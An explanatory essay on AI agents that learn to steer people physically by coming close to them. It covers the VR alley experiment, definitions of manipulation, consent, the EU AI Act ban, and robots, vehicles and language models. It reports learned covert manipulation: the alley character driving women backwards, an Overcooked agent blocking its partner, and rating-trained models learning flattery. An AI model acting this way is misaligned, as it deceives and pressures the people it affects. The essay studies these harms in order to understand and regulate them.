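To find an incentive, they look for a path from the system's action, through a person's behaviour, to the reward. The alley system was designed entirely around such a path. A delivery robot rewarded for speed has one too, because it arrives sooner if pedestrians step aside. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers can hide such an incentive from the system by training it on a false model in which its actions do not affect people. Roboticists do much the same when they make a robot invisible to simulated pedestrians.

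A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it. Harm is hard to define because people disagree about which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it.

### What can a table of 24 numbers intend?

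Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for the system. The agent in the alley is hard to judge by this definition because it had only a table of estimated rewards.

Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a test based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The alley agent could choose among six actions, measured the participant's retreat and received a reward for it, so only foresight is in doubt. The agent's table contains estimates of reward, such as 0.36 for walking forward at close range, and nothing in it represents the participant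 stepping back. But the agent received positive rewards only for retreats, so a positive entry works as a crude prediction that she will retreat.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a test that does not require looking inside the system. They ask whether it would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. The alley agent passes, because it would have learned to favour waving if women had backed away when the character waved and stayed where they were when it came close.

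By this standard, the same step forward can be accidental or intended. Early in a run, the agent might crowd a participant because it was trying out actions. Later, it might take the same step because that action had the highest value. Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation without intent would be too broad, because it would include a harmful action that a system tried only once while exploring.

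The agent also had very little intent, if any. It would have learned the same numbers from a crate that rolled back when pushed, so it could not have targeted a weakness in human decision-making, which Susser and his co-authors require for manipulation. But Kastanis and Slater did target one when they wrote the reward. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, including through the purpose of the product, effects that somebody should have foreseen, or the intent of its designers, which is enough in the case of the alley.

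Steering that nobody requested is harder to classify as manipulation, because nobody wants the person to move. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that rewards a robot for fast deliveries and never checks how it gets past people would fit that description fairly well.

### Six cases

The accounts give different verdicts on the cases below. The last column lists which of Carroll and colleagues' four features is clearly missing.

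| Case | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Pressure? | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley character | Partly | Yes | Yes | Serious harm |
| Characters that coax a bystander to help | No | Yes | Mild | Serious harm |
| Virtual pedestrian that keeps a wearer off a wall | Yes | Yes, unless she knows its purpose | Slight | Harm |
| Delivery robot that people step around | No | No | Mild | Covertness |
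| Car that edges towards a pedestrian | No | Only if it is bluffing | Yes | Covertness, unless it is bluffing |
| Guard who stands close | No | No | Yes | Covertness |

In the alley, a participant's first step back may have been automatic. Continuing for 27 m probably involved some thought, and moving away from a stranger who keeps approaching is sensible. But she did not know that the purpose of the exercise was to make her retreat. The hidden-influence account therefore explains what was wrong with the situation better than the bypassing account does.

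The instruction to move freely helped hide the purpose, because it was an honest invitation that also made each woman more likely to move the way the agent was steering her. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate others with true statements, for example by telling a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes.

There was also an element of coercion. Kastanis and Slater write that the agent had to get close enough to "trap" the participant, so that she could only go backwards or do nothing. For a woman who could not bear to have the man so near, the only acceptable option was to go backwards. But someone who coerces people normally has to let them know what he wants, and few of the women said they had worked out the agent's goal. Even fewer may actually have worked it out, since people tend to say yes when researchers ask whether they noticed something.

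"Manipulate" is therefore a fair word for what happened in the alley, mainly because the women did not know the goal. The researchers could test how much this mattered by telling half the participants that the character would try to drive them to the far end. If these women still backed away as often as the others, knowing about the influence would be little protection against it, and the bypassing account would be more convincing.

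The bystander experiment is closer to ordinary persuasion, because a victim's glance gives someone a reason to step in, even though the victim is virtual. Participants did not know that an agent was choosing when the victim looked at them, but a film director also chooses shots for their effect on an audience. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition of manipulation might wrongly include a story that plays on people's emotions.

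Whether the car manipulates pedestrians depends on why they give way. If they know it will always stop in time but dislike having it so near, it is putting open pressure on them, as the guard does. If they give way only because they think it might hit them, the car is bluffing. That is deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. Camara and Fox's traffic data cannot separate dislike of closeness from fear of being hit, so it is unclear which kind of car they have proposed.

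Even a visible approach can have a hidden purpose. When the car designed by Sadigh and colleagues inches forward to test how another driver will respond, the driver can see it move but may not realise that it is a test. Similarly, a guard could pretend to read a notice beside a visitor until the visitor felt crowded and left. A guard who was plainly asking for room might stand at the same distance, but only the pretence would count as hidden influence.

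### Consent and debriefing

An ethics committee at Barcelona's Hospital Clínic approved the alley experiment. The women read an information sheet, heard an explanation and signed a consent form, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. Although the women had agreed to enter a virtual environment, they had not agreed to let a character steer them down the alley.

Carroll and colleagues argue that people cannot consent to influence they do not know about. People can, however, agree to join a study knowing that the researchers will not reveal its purpose until it is over. This consent can make the study acceptable, but the influence is still covert.

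A debriefing gives participants the missing information too late to change what they did, but it lets researchers ask whether they would have agreed if they had known. Carroll and colleagues make a similar suggestion for recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. They propose asking users how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change.

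Participants in *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* knew more before they started. The researchers left the scenario out of the advertisement but explained it before participants gave written consent, and told them they could stop at any time without giving a reason. Rovira and Slater still describe their method as getting people to carry out tasks they are unaware of.

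The researchers compare their approach with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Modern ethics standards rule out repeating those experiments. Slater's group ran a version with a virtual victim and got similar results, with less stress. In a later study, participants often tried to help the virtual victim by hinting at the right answers. Knowing that nobody is suffering therefore makes such a study easier on participants, but the situation still influences them.

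Research in virtual reality may call for more than the usual consent form. In *Real Virtuality* (2016), the philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed a code of conduct for such research and recommended telling participants that virtual reality can have lasting effects on their behaviour and that some risks may be unknown. They also warned that control over everything a person sees and hears creates powerful new means of manipulation, particularly in commercial or political hands. *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (Slater and colleagues, 2020) considers what may go wrong as virtual scenes become harder to distinguish from real ones.

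Neither consent nor debriefing is available on a pavement, where nobody explains to a pedestrian afterwards why a delivery robot came so close.

### Does a good goal make a difference?

The virtual pedestrian would protect the wearer, who might otherwise walk into a wall. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. By that definition, the pedestrian does the wearer no harm if it works as intended. It would still influence her covertly if she mistook it for part of the crowd.

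A good goal therefore removes the harm but not the secrecy. Carroll and colleagues note that some people regard even beneficial manipulation as harmful because it overrides a person's judgement. Here the designer can avoid the problem by telling the wearer at the start that characters may cross her path to keep her away from the walls. She would probably welcome this, and might still step aside without thinking.

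It also matters whose goal the steering serves. Kastanis and Slater conclude by recommending systems that make the user's goal the primary objective. The wearer near the wall shares the system's goal. The women in the alley had no wish to reach the far end, which was the researchers' goal.

Helping the victim of an attack is a good goal too, but it can be dangerous for the helper. Nobody could get hurt in the virtual bar. If a similar system encouraged people to step into real fights, its designers would be risking other people's safety.

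### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, sets out four conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
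3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
4. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the techniques must plausibly cause both the distortion and the harm. It describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets these conditions. The Commission published them in February 2025 and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

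The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering systems that learn to manipulate people without any human wanting them to, although the word "purposefully" might suggest that somebody has to intend the manipulation. It cites Carroll and colleagues in support. Franklin and colleagues proposed a narrower interpretation of the word, based on incentives, intent and covertness. The ban doesn't cover merely incidental manipulation, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where serious harm is likely. Under the Commission's interpretation, unrequested steering could therefore meet the second condition.

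Recital 29, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, also includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. It cites virtual reality as something that could make manipulation easier, because it allows "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented". This does not ban persuasive virtual characters as such, since a technique must also meet the other conditions.

Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. The European Commission considers that an informed decision can require knowing how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. If the system tailors its influence to each person, they may consider individuals instead. That approach would suit an agent that learns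 from scratch with every user.

The harm condition excludes far more cases. The guidelines place bruises and temporary discomfort below the threshold, although harm may count for more if it is frequent or affects many people or vulnerable groups.

The ban remains in force in December 2026, and breaking it can still cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a law amending the EU AI Act took effect in July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The amendment also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), they concern sexual imagery that AI systems generate without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect steering.

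According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the bans for systems built into very large online platforms and for those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle the rest, which would normally include a small learning agent in a headset game.

### The alley and the car under the ban

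The Act did not exist when Kastanis and Slater ran their experiment. A similar study today would probably fall outside it, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission specifically says that research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli is permitted, though it expects researchers to follow ethical standards.

If a company sold the alley as a game, the exemption would no longer apply. The character is visible, so his approach is not subliminal. But he exploits a predictable reaction for a purpose the player does not know about, which could well make the technique purposefully manipulative. The player might have stood still if she had known the purpose, so the technique arguably materially distorts her behaviour. The case would most likely fail on harm, because a few minutes of discomfort are not enough.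 It would be much stronger if the agent drove players backwards into real furniture, or kept them away from the exit of a virtual casino until they had lost their savings.

The car fits the ban's description less closely. A pedestrian who gives way to an approaching vehicle usually understands the situation, so the car has not obviously impaired her decision. A bluffing car comes closer to deception. A single encounter might cause only discomfort, but a fleet could cause it many times a day, and an injury would be more serious. The exemption for testing before a product goes on sale excludes tests in real-world conditions, so it would not protect a company that tried this on a public street.

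It is also unclear whether the ban applies to the car. As adopted in 2024, Article 2(2) of the Act leaves high-risk AI systems in type-approved road vehicles largely to vehicle legislation.

Where the Act does apply, Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This prohibition also requires significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. A vehicle that learned to crowd frail older people more because they gave way more easily might meet this test if some of them fell. A vehicle that singled out timid people in good health would not, because timidity is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

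## How does the risk differ between headsets, robots, vehicles and screens?

The machine an agent controls affects both how easily the agent could learn to steer people and how much harm it could do. A self-driving vehicle would have to practise on pedestrians to learn which ones give way most easily, and one badly judged approach could kill somebody. An agent in a headset game could misjudge thousands of approaches without hurting anyone.

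| | Headset | Robot | Vehicle | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well does it sense people's responses? | Very well | Fairly well | Fairly well, but it may misread them | Clicks and words well, bodies hardly at all |
| How many trials does it get? | Dozens per session, with many users at once | One or a few per encounter | One or a few per encounter, across a fleet | Almost unlimited |
| What does a failed trial cost? | Usually seconds of play | Annoyance, a fright or a fall | Anything up to a death | Almost nothing |
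| How much of what people perceive does it control? | Nearly everything they see and hear | Its own body and sounds | Its own movement, lights and horn | One window |
| Can people leave? | Yes, if they realise they should | Usually, but less easily in a narrow space | From the kerb, but not always from the road | Yes, by looking away |
| How badly can they be hurt? | Falls and collisions, or worse outdoors | Falls and knocks | Death | No direct physical injury |
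| Has an agent learned to move people by coming close? | Yes, in the alley | No known study | No known study | No known study |

### Headsets

A headset must track its wearer's head closely to redraw the scene as she moves. The software also sets each virtual character's position, so it can calculate the distance between the wearer and a character without estimating it from a camera image. An agent can therefore detect even a small retreat almost at once. However, it cannot measure how close the character looked to her, and people in headsets often misjudge distance.

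Trials are also easy to get. The alley agent could take about 85 actions in seven minutes. If 10,000 people a day played a game for that long, a similar agent would get 850,000 trials a day with real people and would not need simulated ones. It could also start each new player from what it had learned with earlier ones, as the agent in the football bar did. Most failures would delay a player by a few seconds. A player who felt harassed might quit for good, but the agent would learn to avoid this only if its reward took quitting into account.

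An agent that controls nearly everything a headset wearer sees and hears can steer her without relying on closeness or any other social cue. In redirected walking, the software slowly turns the virtual scene as the wearer walks. She corrects for the turn without noticing, and follows a curve through the real room while believing she is walking straight. Designers use this to fit a large virtual world into a small room. *Redirection Controller Using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learned to redirect walkers and reduced the number of resets, which are interruptions to turn the walker away from an obstacle. *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (2025), a survey, cites at least three more projects that used RL for redirected walking.

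Redirected walking normally keeps a headset wearer from hitting walls. In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022) considered how someone could use such methods to hurt the wearer. They held two workshops, each with four researchers or designers, who imagined virtual reality 10 to 20 years ahead and came up with 19 scenarios. In seven of these, the attacker controls how the wearer walks or moves her arm, for example by redirecting her towards a staircase. Others rely on a mismatch between the virtual and real surroundings, such as a virtual chair with no real chair behind it. The wearer will sit on it without checking if she has learned that every virtual chair in her flat matches a real one.

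Eight people imagined possible attacks in the workshops, and Tseng and colleagues say that this method cannot establish how likely such attacks are. They also wrote two small programs to show how easily a developer could use published techniques to cause harm. One could make a wearer misjudge a step, and the other could make her hit her own headset with a controller. They did not test either program on participants because of the risk of injury. They cite a more concrete security finding, in which researchers exploited a software flaw to direct a wearer to another physical location without her knowledge. None of these attacks involved a learning agent.

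A wearer can escape all of this by taking off the headset, but she has no reason to if she doesn't realise something is steering her. Tseng and colleagues add that she may believe she moved of her own accord and blame herself for an accident. How badly she gets hurt depends on where she is. In a cleared room she might fall or hit a wall, but in one outdoor scenario the game leads her onto an open road, where a car hits her.

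Tseng and colleagues recommend that applications disclose why they use such techniques and let people switch them off. They also suggest that app stores check for them and that headsets monitor differences between a person's virtual and real movements. Monitoring could catch redirected walking, which depends on such a difference, but it would miss a character that stands too close. A wearer who steps back half a metre in the room also steps back half a metre in the scene, so the headset would have to monitor the character to detect this.

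### Limits on how close a character can come

In February 2022, Meta added an invisible boundary to its social platform, Horizon Worlds, that keeps avatars almost 4 feet (1.2 m) apart (Sharma, 2022, *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues*). If someone tries to cross it, the system stops their forward movement. Meta began letting people switch the boundary off in March. When two people with different settings meet, the stricter setting applies. In December 2023, Meta made avatars that come too close fade faster and adjusted the boundary to make high fives easier.

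According to Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds*, users aged 13 or over have a personal boundary by default against anyone who doesn't follow them back. Children aged 10 to 12 have a boundary against everyone and cannot turn it off. Parents can lock a teenager's setting. Even with the boundary off, two avatars cannot stand in the same place.

These rules are about avatars that people control. Neither Sharma nor Meta's help article mentions computer-controlled characters, so it is unclear whether the boundary would stop one. This matters more now that creators can expect to fill their worlds with such characters. Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools* announced characters, for both headsets and phones, that have bodies and use a language model to hold conversations. Meta planned to let AI trigger their actions in the world later. The announcement mentions no limit on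 how close they can come.

Even if the boundary did apply to characters, it might not prevent steering, because six of ten women in the alley's Social group still backed all the way to the target under almost the same limit. The boundary also wouldn't apply in games outside Horizon Worlds, whose future in headsets is doubtful. Engadget's *Meta isn't shutting down its VR metaverse after all* reported that Meta would keep existing games running in virtual reality for the "foreseeable future". But Whitfield (2026), in *Horizon Worlds Leaves VR for Good on Sunday*, wrote in June that this support was about to end.

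### Robots

A robot has to use its sensors to work out where people are. Depth sensors measure distance directly, although a pillar or another person can still block their view of someone. Cameras are cheaper, but software has to judge closeness from a picture. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested whether three small open models that take both images and text could sort 1,243 pictures from a robot's camera into four levels of danger, based loosely on Hall's zones.

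All three models did about as well as random guessing. One version of the Qwen model recognised 79% of the most dangerous scenes, but it also raised many false alarms. Further training on 200 pictures made little difference. These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Rudas and Kuzmenko did not test larger ones. The result is a reason not to rely on a small model and a single camera, but it is not evidence that robots in general cannot sense how people respond.

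An agent learns from people more slowly through a robot than through a headset. A robot that approached one new person every minute for eight hours would get 480 trials a day, so matching the headset game above would take nearly 1,800 such robots. Trials with pedestrians can't be sped up, and every clumsy approach affects a real person. Most roboticists therefore train robots in simulation. What a robot learns there about pushing depends partly on whether the simulated people can see it.

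Robots could still learn on the street. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues built a robot that adapted to real people through RL, although it was rewarded for making them comfortable. A robot with as few choices as the alley agent could in principle learn from a few dozen pedestrians that driving forward clears the way. No published study appears to show a physical robot learning to move people by coming too close.

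Supervision rules may make such learning harder. In Zurich, police stopped a delivery robot on wheeled legs in September 2025, and the federal roads office classified it as a vehicle. SRF, the Swiss broadcaster, reports that such robots may use approved routes but a human operator must always supervise them. An operator could interrupt a robot that kept crowding people, but an operator watching for collisions might not notice the crowding.

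A robot controls much less of what people perceive than a headset does. It can move, make sounds and switch on lights, but people can still see the street around it and can usually walk away. Walking away is harder in a narrow space, or for someone who hasn't noticed the robot.

### A fright in Macau

On 5 March 2026, an elderly woman stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane in Macau to check her phone. According to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*, a humanoid robot promoting an education centre stopped behind her. When she turned round, its lights alarmed her and she felt unwell. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) adds that the robot could not get past her and had simply been waiting.

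A woman startled by a humanoid robot went to hospital for treatment, although police said the robot had not touched or injured her. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) describes a video in which the robot waves its arms while she shouts at it for making her heart race. She did not press charges. Police reminded the operator, a man in his 50s who said he was running a test, to avoid alarming passers-by.

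The robot combined programmed movements with remote control under staff supervision, so this was not learned steering. The woman also confronted the robot instead of backing away, so it did not steer her successfully. But the case shows that a robot can cause harm just by being close. In Seoul, people touched wheeled delivery robots and did not seem to mind having them nearby, but designers cannot assume that people will accept the same closeness from a humanoid that appears behind them in the evening.

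The incident also shows a gap in the rewards that roboticists use. A robot that stops behind someone and waits has avoided a collision and given way, so many social navigation rewards would score this well, especially those that measure only contact or how far the person moved. To count it as a failure, the reward would need to include how near the robot stood, whether the person could see it, or how she reacted when she did.

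Two legislators, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, responded by calling for tighter rules. They asked for:

- guidelines for different classes of robot
- a clear boundary between public safety and individual privacy
- a compulsory register of robots, and compulsory insurance against liability
- clearer responsibility when something goes wrong, and better control of risks
- tighter limits on using robots in advertising and at public events
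- advance notice to the public and supervision on the spot

Advance notice might have helped the woman most, since she was caught by surprise. Supervision would have added little because staff were already there. The list does not include a minimum distance. Marques (2026) reports in *Coutinho seeks clear definition of rights and duties of robots* that another lawmaker was still asking the government in late June to define in law what a robot is.

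Mainland China is further along. In early December, its industry ministry published a plan for nine compulsory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoid robots that is due within 18 months. Hoje Macau's *Pequim prepara limites ao “acompanhamento emocional excessivo” de robôs humanoides* (2026) reports that robots will need defined limits on their behaviour, a button that turns off emotional interaction at once, and explicit consent before touching someone in an intimate interaction. The report does not mention distance, so the standard would cover a robot that stood too close without touching anyone only if the general limits on behaviour included distance.

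### Vehicles

A self-driving car already has to track pedestrians to avoid hitting them, so it can record whether someone stops when it approaches. It is harder to tell whether that person was giving way, was reading a message, or never meant to cross. An agent that counted every stop as a success would attribute to its approach some stops that it didn't cause. The alley agent made a similar mistake when a woman kept retreating from a man who was already far behind her.

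One car encounters most pedestrians only briefly and may never encounter them again, which gives the agent little to learn from. A fleet could make up for this by pooling thousands of encounters a day, but the agent would then learn how people respond on average. Driving behavior that works on average could be dangerous for someone who walks slowly or doesn't hear the car.

Exploration is the main obstacle. The alley agent made about 13 random choices in a full seven-minute run, and the worst possible result was a step in the wrong direction. A car that chose at random near a crossing might accelerate toward a pedestrian when it was too late to stop. Its designers could limit random choices to moments when the car could still brake in time, but they would be relying on their estimates of the road surface and the car's reaction time.

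A pedestrian can avoid the car by staying on the kerb, but she can't once she is in the road and inside the trust zone. The car controls little of what she perceives except its own approach, which is hard to ignore.

The vehicles in earlier experiments did not need to explore in this way, because their designers gave them a game to solve or a model of the other driver. No published study appears to have let a vehicle learn from real pedestrians that coming close makes them yield.

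### Screens

A figure on an ordinary screen cannot enter anyone's personal space. It can grow larger or lean forward, but the viewer still sees it on a desk in front of her. If she pushes her chair back, she moves away from the desk, but her position in the figure's world stays the same. Without a camera, the software could not detect the movement. She can also look away, and nothing on the screen can knock her over.

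An agent on a screen has many other advantages. It can reach millions of people at once, record every click and word, and fail repeatedly with almost no consequences. It can also move people physically, as a navigation app does when it directs drivers across a city. But the app does this through language, usually openly, and at the driver's request.

Closeness can still matter between characters on a screen. In Second Life, people's characters kept their distance from each other even though the players were sitting at keyboards. An agent might therefore learn to steer a player's character by moving its own character closer.

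Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) provide the closest demonstration so far in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players make and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Experimenting on people can be unsafe, so their agent learned offline, from recordings of earlier games between humans.

In one task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and leave. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but the agent combined two things that different players had done: leaving plates on counters and picking up nearby plates.

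In another task, soups made only with tomatoes earned double, and the agent also estimated what its partner was trying to do. When the partner headed for the onions, the agent's character stood in the way until the partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to cooking.

Hong and colleagues tested their agents with ten people. The agent that estimated its partner's strategy received more reward than the other agents, and its reward rose between the first 100 and last 100 turns of a game. All the agents did about equally well with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did rather than from cooking better.

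The tomato reward does not include the partner's movements, so the blocking resembles unrequested steering more than the alley does. However, Hong and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent had to influence its partner to do well. For the blocking task, they had also told one player in each recorded game about the bonus, which encouraged that player to try to influence the other. The agent used its character as an obstacle, so the game is evidence that an agent can learn to steer people by its position, but not that it can learn to do so by using personal space.

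Outside games, the cost of running trials gives people some protection, which offline learning weakens. A company could train an agent on recordings of people stepping aside for its robots, without running any experiments on the street. The agent might then learn to clear the pavement by combining parts of ordinary encounters. It is uncertain how well this would work, because the kitchen in Hong and colleagues' study is far simpler than a street.

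### Language models

A developer can also train a language model on users' ratings of its answers, so that the user's reaction produces the reward, as a woman's retreat did in the alley. If users rate flattering answers higher, training will favour flattery even though nobody asked for it. Hong and colleagues warn about a similar problem in recommender systems, where influence with the wrong objective has wasted people's time and contributed to polarisation. They suggest dialogue as a more realistic test of their own method. However, ratings of text contain no information about distance, so a model could not use them to learn when somebody will step back.

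Language models can already choose where characters stand. *Social Agent* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that animates two people in conversation. A language model infers their relationship from what they are going to say. It then decides whether they should sit or stand, picks one of three distance categories based on Hall's theory, and places them face to face, side by side or at an angle. Fixed rules turn these choices into metres and degrees, because Zhang and colleagues found language models too limited at reasoning about space directly. During the conversation, the model also checks the characters' positions and head directions, and adjusts how they interact, including their gaze.

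Both speakers are animated, so no real person is there to back away, and the model receives no reward for making anyone move. But it doesn't have to learn proxemics by trial and error, because its designers put the relevant findings into its instructions. If a similar model controlled a character facing a real person, a designer could instruct it to use closeness to move that person. The number of trials would then matter much less than it did in the alley.

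Virtual characters and robots are becoming more responsive to people. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025), a review, reports that players expected characters to react to their closeness and eye contact, which gives developers a reason to give a model that information. Most of the expressive systems it covers had not been tested in fully immersive virtual reality. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes robots that use language models to produce new social signals and start interactions themselves. No published experiment appears to have let a language model choose a character's or robot's distance from a live person and rewarded it based on where that person went.
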